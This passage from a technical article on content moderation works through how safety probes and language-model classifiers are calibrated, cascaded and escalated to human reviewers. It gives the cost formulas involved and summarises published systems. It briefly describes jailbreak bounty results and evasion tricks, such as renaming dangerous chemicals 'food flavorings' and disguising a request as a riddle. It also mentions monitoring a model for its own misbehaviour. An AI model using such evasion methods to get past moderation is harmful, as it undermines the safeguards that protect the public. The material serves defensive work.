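*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of guard, whose score is close to a likelihood ratio. The model hides parts of a text and measures how well it can fill them in, first assuming the text is unsafe and then assuming it is safe. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods. Its average calibration error was 8.75 points, compared with 13.84 for Qwen3Guard. The researchers convert the score to a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe text are equally common. For live traffic, a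 developer can instead add the log-odds of each category's base rate to the score.

### The cheapest moderator at each base rate

Hu also compares the models by average weighted error, which combines misses and false positives using the same formula as the earlier threshold search. Of the six general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-32B has the lowest weighted error over most of the range. OLMo has the lowest when harmful content is rare, and Gemma-2-9B does when harmful content is common and misses are weighted heavily.

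On average, Qwen flags 18.6% of benign items and misses 8.7% of harmful ones, while OLMo flags 9.8% and misses 54.1%. If the two errors are equally bad, OLMo is the better choice when under 16% of items are harmful. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false flag, OLMo is better only when under about 2% are harmful.

Hu's comparison leaves out the option of flagging nothing, which has an expected loss equal to the base rate times the loss from a miss. On these averages, wherever OLMo has a lower expected loss than Qwen, flagging nothing has a lower expected loss than either. At a base rate of 0.2%, Qwen is worth running only if a miss is at least 100 times as bad as a false positive. Choosing the moderator with the fewest false positives is therefore a poor response to a low base rate if its threshold stays at 50%. With calibrated scores, the developer can raise the threshold and flag only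 the strongest cases.

### Estimating the base rate

All of these corrections depend on a base rate that the developer has to estimate from unlabelled traffic. For a common category, people can estimate it by reading a random sample, but if a category makes up 1 in 100,000 exchanges, a random sample of 10,000 will usually contain no violations.

Counting the probe's own flags seems like a cheap alternative. If the probe flags a share $q$ of traffic, then

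$$b = \frac{q - \text{FPR}}{(1-\text{miss rate}) - \text{FPR}}$$

The earlier harassment probe flagged 1.168% of exchanges, with a miss rate of 15% and a false positive rate of 1%. The formula gives a base rate of 0.00168/0.84, or 0.2%, which is correct. But if the false positive rate were actually 1.1%, the same flag rate would imply a base rate of 0.08%, and at 1.2% the estimate would be negative. This method works only when violations are common compared with false positives.

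Sampling by score makes better use of the reviewers' time. The developer divides traffic into score bands, labels a random sample from each, and scales the results up. A hypothetical million exchanges might look like this:

| Score | Exchanges | Labelled | Violations found | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 1,000 | 200 | 30 | 150 |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 19,000 | 400 | 2 | 95 |
| Below 0.3 | 980,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

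The estimate is 245 violations per million, or about 0.025%. Most of the uncertainty is in the bottom band. Finding no violations in 1,000 exchanges from that band is consistent with a rate as high as 0.3%, which would mean almost 3,000 more violations. A language-model classifier could screen 50,000 exchanges from the band and pass anything suspicious to a person. If this screening found no violations, the upper limit would fall from almost 3,000 to about 60, provided the classifier misses few violations of the kind that the probe misses.

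The same labels can calibrate the probe if the developer weights each one by the number of exchanges it represents. A label from the top band represents 5 exchanges, one from the middle band 47.5, and one from the bottom band 980. With those weights, Platt scaling fits the live mix even though the reviewers mostly read high-scoring exchanges. Because a single violation among the bottom-band labels would shift the result a lot, the developer should sample more from that band before relying on the calibration.

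Base rates also change between labelling rounds. In 2002, Marco Saerens and colleagues described a way to update them from unlabelled data. The developer corrects every score using the current estimate of the base rate, averages the resulting probabilities, takes that average as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. This works well if the scores were already calibrated. But in a rare category, a tiny overestimate on each of a million permitted exchanges can add more to the average than all the real violations do.

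### Categories with few violations

A category with only 15 known violations has too little data for its own isotonic fit, and even the two parameters in Platt scaling will be unreliable. The developer can use data from other categories to estimate the slope $a$, because it mostly reflects how overconfident the probes are, which is probably similar for probes trained in the same way on the same model. The offset can't be shared like this because it depends on the category's base rate, and base rates sometimes differ by a factor of 1,000.

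Full pooling uses a single slope for every category and a separate offset for each category $k$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = az + c_k$$

The developer can then set $c_k$ without fitting it to individual labels, by choosing the value that makes the average probability over live traffic equal the category's estimated base rate.

Shrinkage is a compromise between the pooled slope and the category's own. If $\hat a_k$ is the category's estimate, $e_k$ its standard error, $\bar a$ the average slope and $v$ the standard deviation of true slopes between categories, then

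$$a_k = w\,\hat a_k + (1-w)\,\bar a, \qquad w = \frac{v^2}{v^2+e_k^2}$$

Suppose the average slope is 0.5 and $v$ is 0.2. A rare category's own estimate is 1.4, with a standard error of 0.6. The weight $w$ is 0.1, so the slope becomes 0.59. If one exchange's log-odds are 4 higher than another's, its odds of a violation are about 270 times as high with a slope of 1.4, but about 11 times as high with a slope of 0.59. A common category with a standard error of 0.05 would get a weight of 0.94 and keep nearly all of its own estimate.

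The developer can test whether pooling is safe by taking a category with plenty of labels, keeping only 15 of its violations, and comparing the shrunken estimate with the one from the full data. Borrowing slopes from another model's classifiers is riskier, because the best temperatures in Hu's results differed more than threefold between models.

### Several probes on the same traffic

Every exchange passes through all the probes, so each probe can add false positives. If ten probes each flag 1% of permitted content and their errors are independent, together they flag $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%. If they all flag the same exchanges, the total is still 1%. With 55 probes, as in the experiment by Shah and colleagues, the total ranges from 1% if the errors coincide completely to 42% if they are independent. Those probes had nearly parallel weights, so many of their errors would probably coincide.

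The only reliable way to find the probes' combined false-positive rate is to run them all on one sample of permitted traffic and count the exchanges that at least one of them flags. Dividing an overall limit of 0.1% equally among ten probes guarantees that the combined rate stays within the limit, but leaves part of it unused if several probes wrongly flag the same exchanges.

Rare categories make up a much larger share of the total than of the violations. In a million exchanges, the second probe from the start of this section catches nine or ten violations and may add 10,000 false positives. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false block, the cost rule sets the threshold at a calibrated probability of 1%. For a probe trained on balanced data, that threshold corresponds to a raw score of about 0.999 at this base rate, which would remove many of those flags.

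Calibrated probabilities also replace taking the highest raw score. The earlier exchange with a 4% chance of violating each of three categories has a 4% to 12% chance of violating at least one, depending on how much the categories overlap.

A category can also need more than one calibration. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested public guards on three benchmarks with unfamiliar input, such as customer-written rules and logs of AI agents using tools. Each guard had a calibration error above 30 points on at least one benchmark. The smallest Qwen3Guard had errors of 2 to 9 points on eight sets of ordinary prompts and responses, but 39 to 49 points on the unfamiliar formats.

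The researchers then trained a version of that model on 1,000 cases, each rewritten as a prompt, a response, a conversation and agent logs. The training penalised the model when its confidence on one format exceeded the average probability it gave the right label on the others. The average error on unfamiliar formats was 7.9 points with the penalty and about 30 without it. Temperature scaling reduced the error without the penalty only to 18.5. The temperature came from the project's own validation data, so the result mainly shows how poorly a single temperature transfers to new formats.

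Writing style and the source of a response can have similar effects. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, one model's best cut-off for separating correct from incorrect medical answers ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across the four styles. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, WildGuard's error on jailbreak responses ranged from 9.2 to 37.3 points, depending on which model wrote them. A developer should therefore check each language and each type of input separately, including images if the model accepts them. A probe also needs recalibrating when its underlying model changes.

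Length needs a check too, especially if the probe takes a maximum over tokens. One remedy is to add the number of tokens $n$ to Platt scaling:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = az + c + d\log n$$

A negative $d$ lowers the probability for a long text with the same maximum score.

Dividing a category by language, format and length quickly leaves too few violations in each group to calibrate it separately. Nearly every group has plenty of permitted content, though, so the developer can first compare false positive rates at the same threshold. Groups with similar rates can share a calibration. A group that differs can get its own offset and keep the shared slope until it has enough violations to fit its own slope.

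## Sending uncertain cases to a language-model classifier

The decision rule so far allows only two actions, passing and blocking. If an exchange has a 10% chance of being a credible threat, passing it risks serious harm, and blocking it will probably withhold a harmless reply. The system can instead escalate the exchange to a second stage, where a language model reads all of it and classifies it under the policy. The developer then needs a pass threshold and a block threshold for each category, with the escalation band between them.

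### The price of a second opinion

In 1957 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should withhold an answer. Suppose every misreading carries a penalty of 1 and every withheld answer carries a penalty of $d$. The machine should withhold an answer whenever its most likely answer has more than a $d$ chance of being wrong. With two possible answers and a $d$ of 0.1, it should do so when both answers have probabilities between 10% and 90%. Researchers now call this Chow's rule, and they call withholding an answer the reject option.

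Chow's rule treats all errors as equally bad and gives a refusal a fixed cost. In moderation, a miss and a false block have different costs, and the language model that takes over can also be wrong. Let $r$ be the cost of escalating an exchange, which includes the extra computation and the delay to the user. Let $a$ be the second stage's false positive rate and $m$ its miss rate, both measured on escalated exchanges. With $p$, $M$ and $F$ as before, the three actions have these expected costs:

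$$\text{pass: } pM \qquad \text{block: } (1-p)F \qquad \text{escalate: } r + pmM + (1-p)aF$$

Escalating is cheaper than passing when $r + pmM + (1-p)aF < pM$. Collecting the terms in $p$ gives the pass threshold:

$$p > \frac{r+Fa}{M(1-m)+Fa}$$

Blocking is cheaper than escalating when $(1-p)F < r + pmM + (1-p)aF$, which gives the block threshold:

$$p > \frac{F(1-a)-r}{F(1-a)+Mm}$$

Suppose a miss is as bad as 20 false blocks, a call to the language model is a hundredth as bad as a false block, and the model wrongly flags 5% of permitted exchanges and misses 10% of violations. The pass threshold is then 0.06/18.05, or 0.33%, and the block threshold is 0.94/2.95, or 32%. For the exchange with a 10% chance of being a threat, the expected loss, measured in false blocks, is 2 for passing, 0.9 for blocking and about 0.26 for escalating.

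If the second stage never errs and the two kinds of error are equally bad, the thresholds become $r/F$ and $1-r/F$, which is Chow's rule.

The cost of a call is hard to compare with the harm of a false block, but a developer often knows how many calls the system can make. The developer can then start with a low $r$ and raise it until the number of escalated exchanges fits that limit. Using the same $r$ for every category sends the calls where they prevent the most harm.

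### Why the band is lopsided

Without a second stage, the threshold in this example would be 1/21, or 4.8%. The band runs from far below that figure to far above it, and none of it is near 50%. The reason is easiest to see in odds. If $r$ is small enough to ignore, the band covers

$$\frac{F}{M}\cdot\frac{a}{1-m} \;<\; \frac{p}{1-p} \;<\; \frac{F}{M}\cdot\frac{1-a}{m}$$

A flag from the second stage multiplies the odds of a violation by $(1-m)/a$, here 18. A clean verdict divides them by $(1-a)/m$, here 9.5. An exchange belongs in the band only if one of those verdicts would change what the system does. If the probability of a violation is 0.1%, a flag raises it only to 1.8%, which is below the 4.8% blocking threshold, so the system would pass the exchange with either verdict. If the probability is 50%, a clean verdict lowers it only to 9.5%, so the system would block the exchange with either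 verdict.

| Case | $M$ | $r$ | $a$ | $m$ | Pass below | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 20 | 0.01 | 5% | 10% | 0.33% | 32% |
| A more severe tier | 200 | 0.01 | 5% | 10% | 0.03% | 4.5% |
| An expensive second stage | 20 | 0.5 | 5% | 10% | 3.0% | 15% |
| A second stage that errs more often | 20 | 0.01 | 20% | 50% | 2.1% | 7.3% |
| A second stage that costs too much | 20 | 0.9 | 5% | 10% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

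Here $F$ is always 1. In the more severe tier, the formula gives a block threshold of 4.5%, so exchanges at that level are blocked without a second opinion even though the policy permits 19 in 20 of them. The threshold is this low because the second stage would miss a tenth of the violations, and each miss is as bad as 200 false blocks. A developer who finds so many false blocks unacceptable can look for a better second stage. Cutting its miss rate to 1% would move the block threshold back up to 32%.

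On the probe's raw scale, the band can lie very close to 1. If a category makes up 1 exchange in 100,000 and the probe was trained on balanced data, the first row's thresholds of 0.33% and 32% correspond to raw scores of about 0.997 and 0.99998, so an exchange that scores 0.5 is far below the band.

### When the band vanishes

Escalation has its best chance at the probability where passing and blocking cost the same. If it isn't cheaper there, it isn't cheaper anywhere. The band therefore exists only when

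$$r < (1-a-m)\,\frac{FM}{F+M}$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.81, so a call that costs as much as 0.9 false blocks is never worth making. The limit stays below $F$ however bad a miss is, because blocking is always available and causes at most one false block. A call to a language model should cost far less than $F$, though a person's time might not. If $a$ and $m$ add up to 1 or more, the call isn't worth making at any price, because the second stage does no better than blocking at random with some fixed probability.

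The more likely failure in a cascade is that both stages err on the same exchanges. Suppose a developer measures a classifier on a general test set and finds a false positive rate of 5% and a miss rate of 10%. The band contains only exchanges on which the probe was uncertain. If the classifier is also less accurate on these, its rates there could be 20% and 50%. For an exchange with a 20% chance of violating the policy, the developer calculates an expected loss from escalation equivalent to 0.45 false blocks, compared with 0.8 for blocking, so the system escalates. At the higher error rates, the expected loss from escalation is 2.17, almost three times that of blocking.

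So $a$ and $m$ have to come from a labelled sample of escalated exchanges, and ideally from two samples, one near each threshold. Violations near the pass threshold are probably better disguised, so the classifier may miss more of them.

The language-model classifier also can't catch violations that the probe doesn't send to it. If 10% of violations score below the probe's pass threshold, the system misses at least 10% of all violations, however accurate the classifier is.

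### Trusting the probe at both extremes

The cascade that Kramár and colleagues built to detect cyber misuse has the same structure as the derivation. It accepts the probe's classification at both ends of the scale and sends everything in between to Gemini. The researchers counted errors on labelled requests instead of estimating $a$, $m$ or $p$.

They started with a band around the probe's ordinary threshold and widened it equally on both sides. This wastes language-model calls if the probe is more reliable on one side than on the other. They then considered every possible pair of thresholds and found a quick way to pick out the good ones.

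The method sorts the labelled requests by score and starts with Gemini judging all of them. It then reassigns requests from either end of the ranking to the probe. For each number $k$, it calculates how much the error would change if the probe passed the $k$ lowest-scoring requests, and how much it would change if the probe blocked the $k$ highest-scoring ones. The total change is the sum of the two, because reassigning requests at one end doesn't affect the other end.

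Each set of counts makes a jagged curve. The method replaces it with its lower convex hull, the shape of a string pulled tight underneath. Every straight piece of the hull is a batch of requests with a constant change in error per call saved. Merging the pieces from both curves, with the best rate first, gives the best available trade-off between calls and errors. In an invented example with 1,000 requests, the merged list might be:

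| Requests the probe takes over | Change in error, percentage points | Change per 100 calls saved | Calls left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 highest, blocked | −0.05 | −0.25 | 980 |
| 600 lowest, passed | −0.10 | −0.02 | 380 |
| Next 300 lowest, passed | +0.30 | +0.10 | 80 |
| Next 50 highest, blocked | +0.20 | +0.40 | 30 |

The first two batches reduce the error because the probe is right about some requests that the language model gets wrong. A developer who wants the fewest errors stops there, with 38% of requests still going to the language model. A developer willing to accept 0.2 points of error to save 100 calls also takes the third batch and escalates only 8%. This willingness to trade errors for calls corresponds to $r$ in the formulas.

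Each corner of the merged curve is a real pair of thresholds. To reach a point between two corners, the system must choose randomly between their threshold pairs, which is useful only for meeting an exact budget. Kramár and colleagues point out that randomness also helps attackers, who can resend a request until it gets through. They write that the core of the method came from suggestions by Gemini 3.0 Pro DeepThink and other models.

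### What the Gemini cascade achieved

At its best setting, the cascade sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower weighted error than the probe alone (2.64%) or Flash alone (2.04%). The share of requests between that setting's two thresholds is given in one appendix as about 3%. The weights used for these errors count false positives on ordinary traffic most heavily. Another setting did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its inference cost. Sending Flash more requests than the best setting did made the results worse.

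A cascade can beat both of its parts only if they make different mistakes, and here they did:

| Error rate | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False positives, harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False positives, harmless security conversations | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Misses, attacks over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses, attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |
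| Misses, known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |

Flash missed fewer attacks that depended on context, while the probe missed fewer known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and flagged fewer harmless questions about security. Escalating a security professional's question to Flash could therefore make a false block more likely. The more expensive classifier isn't always more accurate for the exchanges in the band, and price is a poor guide in general, since cascades with Flash beat those with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost.

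The size of the cascade's gain is uncertain. The 95% intervals overlap at most settings, and Kramár and colleagues caution against reading much into the order of the methods. Most of the uncertainty comes from the probe, whose results vary with the random starting point of its training. To calculate the cascade's interval, the researchers approximate its error as a weighted average of the probe's and Flash's errors. With 8% of requests escalated, that average is about 2.6%, which is worse than Flash alone, so the approximation can't reproduce the cascade's gain. It treats escalated requests as typical, when they are the ones the probe is uncertain about. The plotted results also come from trying thresholds on the test data, which favours the best setting.

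### Escalating everything suspicious

The probe in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ has a pass threshold but no block threshold, so it never blocks an exchange by itself. Every exchange that scores above the pass threshold goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.

Cunningham and colleagues developed this design from a cascade of two language models. The smaller model was about a third the size of the larger and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. Because the smaller model ran on every exchange, it accounted for about 77% of the system's cost. Replacing it with a probe removes nearly all of that cost.

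For an escalated exchange, the system combines the two scores, expressed as log-odds:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe's score therefore still has slightly more than half of the weight after the language model has scored the exchange. Suppose the system blocks when the total is above zero, and the classifier's score is −2, which favours "harmless". A probe score of 1 gives a total of −0.35, so the exchange passes. A probe score of 3 gives a total of 0.75, so the system blocks the exchange despite the classifier's score.

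The production trial escalated 5.5% of exchanges and marked 0.05% for refusal, so fewer than 1 in 100 escalated exchanges ended in a refusal. The probe can flag exchanges this readily because, as Anthropic explains, the first stage can tolerate more false positives when a flag leads to a closer look instead of a refusal. The final decision has to be much stricter. If the combined score had wrongly flagged 5% of escalated exchanges, as in the earlier example, refusals would have reached about 0.28% of traffic.

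The system needs about 40 times less computation than Anthropic's earlier classifier, which read every exchange. Escalating only 5.5% of traffic would reduce computation 18-fold. The rest of the reduction probably comes mostly from a newer second-stage classifier, since upgrading that stage had already reduced computation threefold in the earlier cascade.

| System | Computation, relative to the oldest | Refusals, share of traffic | Serious jailbreaks found per 1,000 attempts |
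|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The probe's main benefit is its low cost. The final system refused a larger share of traffic than the two before it, but still much less than the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original classifiers in 2025.

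To test robustness, Anthropic paid people to attack the system. They made about 198,000 attempts over roughly 1,700 hours, trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found one serious jailbreak, meaning one that got answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, but no jailbreak that got answers to all eight.

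That is a good result for a system that uses so little compute, but one serious jailbreak is too little evidence to rank it above its predecessor, the cascade of two language models. If the two were equally vulnerable, testers making this many attempts would find at most one serious jailbreak about half the time. No paid tester found a jailbreak that got either system to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did so for the earlier cascade, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

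There is better evidence that the probe and the classifier complement each other. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's ranking of exchanges was less similar to a language-model classifier's than two such classifiers' rankings were to each other. Combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and took less computation. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair on the same attacks they used to measure success, so the measured advantage is probably somewhat too large. Equal weights did nearly as well as the best ones.

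### Escalating the scores nearest the median

McKenzie and colleagues define uncertainty by rank. Their system scores every conversation with a probe, then sends the $k$% with scores closest to the median to a language model. The final score for those conversations is the average of the probe's and the language model's scores. They chose the median over 0.5 because their probes were poorly calibrated, and because a deployed system can estimate the median from its recent scores without labels.

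They also tried sending the highest or the lowest scores instead, and keeping the larger score or only the language model's. Sending scores near the median and averaging the two classifiers' scores gave the most consistent results. The cascade matched a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters while sending it only 40% of conversations. A fine-tuned Gemma model with 1 billion parameters improved the results when combined with the probe, even though it did worse than the probe by itself. But adding a Gemma model of the same size with only a prompt made the results much worse than the probe's alone, because averaging gives the language model's score the same weight even when it is inaccurate.

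Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median score fell roughly at the boundary between the high-stakes conversations and the rest. On live traffic, the median falls among ordinary, permitted exchanges. The earlier harassment probe flagged 1,168 of 100,000 exchanges at a threshold of 0.5, and 170 of those were violations. Sending the 1,168 highest-scoring exchanges to a language model would include all 170, but sending the 1,168 nearest the median would probably include no violations, because the 30 that the probe missed are scattered among almost 99,000 other exchanges.

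McKenzie and colleagues say they wouldn't recommend this selection rule for a deployed system. In a shorter account of the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues add that the cascade can tolerate many false positives from the probe only if most of them fall in the region that gets a second look. When violations are rare, the false positives are at the top of the scale, far from the median.

### Suspicion or uncertainty

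A system that escalates only uncertain exchanges immediately blocks the exchanges with the highest probe scores, which saves a call to the language-model classifier. If a system instead escalates all suspicious exchanges, the classifier checks the highest-scoring ones too. Both systems can use the same threshold for passing low-scoring exchanges.

Checking the top scores makes most sense for rare, severe categories, where even a score of 0.999 from a balanced probe may mean only a 1% chance of a violation. Few scores are that high, so checking them all takes little compute. The cost formula can still favour an outright block when a miss is extremely harmful and the second stage misses many violations, as in the 4.5% case above, but improving the second stage is usually better.

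An upper threshold is more useful for a common category with mild violations. If 1 exchange in 100 is a crude insult, the same score of 0.999 means a 91% chance of a violation. Sending every obvious insult to the language-model classifier would use a lot of compute and change few decisions. The action would also be mild, such as a log entry or a warning, so an occasional mistake matters less.

### Escalating by topic

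OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that first decides only whether an exchange is about cybersecurity, not whether it violates policy. If the exchange is about cybersecurity, a reasoning model judges which part of OpenAI's cyber policy the response falls under and whether the user may see it. The policy distinguishes low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and harmful actions, such as writing working malware or stealing credentials.

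Topic is easier to identify than intent. An attacker who poses as a student or splits an attack over several turns is still talking about cybersecurity, so the conversation reaches the reasoning model. But every harmless question about cybersecurity goes there too, which increases the volume the model has to process. An attacker can also try to hide the topic. In one example from Cunningham and colleagues, a request for instructions to make an acid is written as a riddle about winter's breath.

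| System | What goes to the second stage | Can the first stage block? | Who decides escalated cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini cascade | Scores between two thresholds | Yes | The language model |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | All scores above one threshold | No | A weighted sum of both scores |
| High-stakes probe | Scores nearest the median | It only ranks | The average of both scores |
| GPT-5.4 monitor | Everything on the topic | No | The reasoning model |

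Escalation can lead to something other than a block. The same system card describes account-level thresholds at which repeated flags trigger deeper analysis and sometimes human review. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists classifiers among the safeguards around its newer model, and adds that the model itself refuses a broader range of dual-use requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. A flag therefore affects how later requests are handled as well as the current one.

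Sometimes it is best to have no first stage. OpenAI looks for signs that Astra itself is misbehaving by monitoring every external use in which the model operates tools, even though this takes significant compute. In the cost formula, this corresponds to a pass threshold below the probability of almost every exchange.

### Combining the two scores

Once the probe and the language model have both scored an exchange, the simplest option is to use only the language model's score. This discards evidence if the two make different mistakes. Averaging the scores keeps some of that evidence but rarely gives the right probability.

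Suppose 0.2% of traffic violates a category, and the probe and the classifier, each calibrated on live traffic, both give an exchange a 10% chance of being a violation. Each result raises the odds of a violation by a factor of about 55. If their errors are independent, the two factors multiply, and the combined probability is 86%. If the classifier only repeats what the probe already detected, the probability is still 10%. Averaging the two scores gives 10% in both cases.

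The developer can find out where between those extremes a pair of classifiers lies by fitting a logistic regression to labelled exchanges:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = c + \alpha\,z_{\text{probe}} + \beta\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

This is Platt scaling with two scores instead of one. The labels should come from escalated exchanges, because only those have both scores. These exchanges all have fairly high probe scores, so differences between their probe scores may be less informative than differences across all traffic, and $\alpha$ may be smaller than a test on general data would suggest. The weights can also differ between categories. Anthropic's weights of 0.55 and 0.45 come from one probe, one classifier and one subject.

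A prompted model that answers only yes or no has no score to put into the regression, but its verdict still has a likelihood ratio. With the rates in the first example, a flag raises the probability from 10% to 67%, and a clean verdict lowers it from 10% to 1.2%. The system can compare the new probability with the ordinary threshold of $F/(F+M)$, or send the case to a person if it is still uncertain.

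After combining the scores, the developer has to recalculate the band. The $a$ and $m$ in the formulas are the error rates of the final decision on escalated exchanges, so they change whenever the weights do.

### Giving the classifier the text of the policy

A probe reflects the policy only through its training labels, while a language model can also read the policy text. The second stage can therefore determine how severe a violation is, which the probe's score does not show.

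The policy can reach the model through its training or in its prompt. Anthropic trains its classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what is allowed, so changing the rules requires new examples and more training. OpenAI describes its reasoning monitor as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that takes the policy as part of its prompt. A developer can change that model's rules by editing the policy text, but the model has to read the policy and reason about it for every escalated exchange, which raises $r$.

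The prompt should include the definitions of all the severity tiers in the category that triggered the escalation. A model given only the definition of tier 4 can judge whether an exchange is a credible threat, but not whether a lower tier fits better. The prompt should also give examples close to each boundary, including permitted content that resembles a violation, and allow the model to answer that nothing is wrong. The probe's score is better left out, because a model shown a nearly certain score may simply agree with it, and the combined score would then count the same evidence twice.

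The classifier also needs to see the user's messages along with the reply. Anthropic's older output classifier read only the replies, and attackers got past it by having the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The newer classifier, which reads the whole exchange, had about half as many serious jailbreaks per attempt, although testers found only two in total.

The classifier is most useful if it gives a probability for every tier. McKenzie and colleagues got probabilities from their prompted models by comparing how likely each model was to answer "high-stakes" or "low-stakes". This also avoided the problem of models refusing to discuss the content. The same method works with five answers, one for each tier and one for permitted content. After recalibrating the probabilities on labelled escalated exchanges, the developer can put them into the earlier sum of $p_k G_k$ and choose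 the action with the lowest expected harm.

The system can also limit what a reply contains instead of refusing outright. OpenAI argues that yes-or-no boundaries suit dual-use subjects badly, because a general answer can be safe when a detailed one would help an attacker. It trains its models to give the safe version. A second stage that judges the tier of the reply as well as the intent of the request fits this approach, because the system can then deliver an overview of how a type of attack works and withhold a working exploit.

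Giving a model more detailed instructions or asking it to reason first doesn't always improve its judgement. Kramár and colleagues wrote eight alternatives to their cyber prompt, some more detailed and some much simpler. None reduced misses or false positives without increasing the other. When McKenzie and colleagues asked six models to reason before answering, only one improved substantially, and Llama-3.2-1B, one of the two smallest, gave an invalid answer 77% of the time. Neither group tested the text of severity tiers, and no published study appears to have compared a probe's second stage with and without it. The closest evidence is the FlexBench comparison, in which GPT-5 had a written version of each rule and its F1 still ranged from 71% to 81%.

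A developer can run that comparison on a few hundred labelled escalated exchanges by prompting the same model separately with the full tiers, with only the category's name, and with a plain question about harm. The results also give $a$ and $m$ for the chosen prompt. Editing the policy text can change both, so the developer needs to set new probe thresholds after an edit even though the probe hasn't changed.

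## Sending cases to human reviewers

Some exchanges are still uncertain after a language-model classifier has evaluated them, and others are so serious that the developer wants a person to decide. The formulas for the escalation band still apply when the next stage is human review, but all their inputs change.

A team of reviewers can read only so many cases a day, and a case may wait for hours, whereas a developer can run a classifier on more machines when traffic rises. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) quotes figures showing that Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in 2023. That is more than 130,000 posts per reviewer per day, so software has to decide almost all of them.

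Reviewers also make mistakes, and may make more late in a long shift. Meta reports that in early tests its AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. A developer therefore can't assume reviewers will do better than the classifier, and has to measure their false positive and miss rates on escalated cases too.

Some material harms the reviewers who read it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. A developer can include this harm in the escalation cost $r$ for graphic categories, which narrows the bands for those categories and sends reviewers less of the material.

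### A fixed number of reviews

When a team is fully occupied, each new case displaces another, so a value of $r$ based on reviewers' wages is too low. The right value is the harm that the displaced review would have prevented. The developer can find it as with a limited number of classifier calls, by raising the shared $r$ until the team can handle all the cases it is sent.

Suppose reviewers wrongly flag 5% of permitted exchanges and miss 10% of violations. With all costs measured in false blocks, the bands are:

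| Miss cost | $r$ = 0.05 | $r$ = 0.3 | $r$ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% to 86% | 37% to 62% | No band |
| 20 | 0.55% to 31% | 1.9% to 22% | 3.6% to 12% |
| 200 | 0.06% to 4.3% | 0.19% to 3.1% | 0.36% to 1.7% |

Every band narrows from both ends, and the mildest category's band disappears first. If some cases take longer to review than others, the developer can instead set a minimum benefit per minute of review, so that reviewing a ten-minute conversation must bring ten times the benefit required for a one-minute message.

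The review team also needs spare capacity. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook used to plan its review work. In one simulation, moving a queue to reviewers in Texas gave them 3% more work and raised the share of their time spent working from 96.4% to 99.6%. The average time to a decision rose from 189 to 1,343 seconds. Waits in any queue grow steeply as reviewers approach full capacity, so a developer who plans to fill every review slot will have long delays.

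Traffic and staffing change over the day, so fixed thresholds send too many cases at busy times and too few at quiet ones. Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that responds to the queue. It admits a post of type $k$ when

$$\beta\, g_k\, \ell_k > Q_k$$

Here $g_k$ is the expected harm per hour of relying on the automatic decision, $\ell_k$ is the number of hours for which people will see the post, $Q_k$ is the number of similar posts already waiting, and $\beta$ is a weight. In effect, $r$ increases with the length of the queue, so a case worth admitting when five others are waiting may not be worth admitting when fifty are.

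Lykouris and Weng compared the rule with the best possible system with the same reviewers. The rule's loss beyond that system's grows with the square root of the longest time a post stays in view, while using only AI or only people can make the extra loss grow in direct proportion to that time. The proof assumes that reviewers never err, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

Clearing harmless cases out of the queue also saves review capacity. Meta uses language models to do this when the models are highly confident that a post doesn't violate its policies.

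### Which case to read first

Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a change from reading reports in chronological order to ranking them by severity, likelihood of violation and virality (how fast a post is spreading). Makhijani and colleagues also account for review time, defining "review value" as the number of bad experiences prevented relative to the effort of the review.

An exchange with a language model usually has one reader, so virality matters less. If the system passes any case that nobody reviews, the harm a review prevents per minute is

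$$V = \frac{p(1-m)M - (1-p)aF}{t}$$

where $t$ is the review time in minutes and the other symbols are the same as before. $M$ is the harm that the tier's own action would prevent, which for tier 2 is a warning. For simplicity, the table gives every wrong action a cost of 1.

| Suspected violation | Probability | Miss cost | Minutes | Harm prevented | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demeaning messages, tier 2 | 90% | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
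| Plan to hound a named person, tier 3 | 50% | 20 | 2 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Working exploit, tier 3 | 30% | 20 | 6 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| Credible threat of violence, tier 4 | 4% | 200 | 2 | 7.2 | 3.6 |

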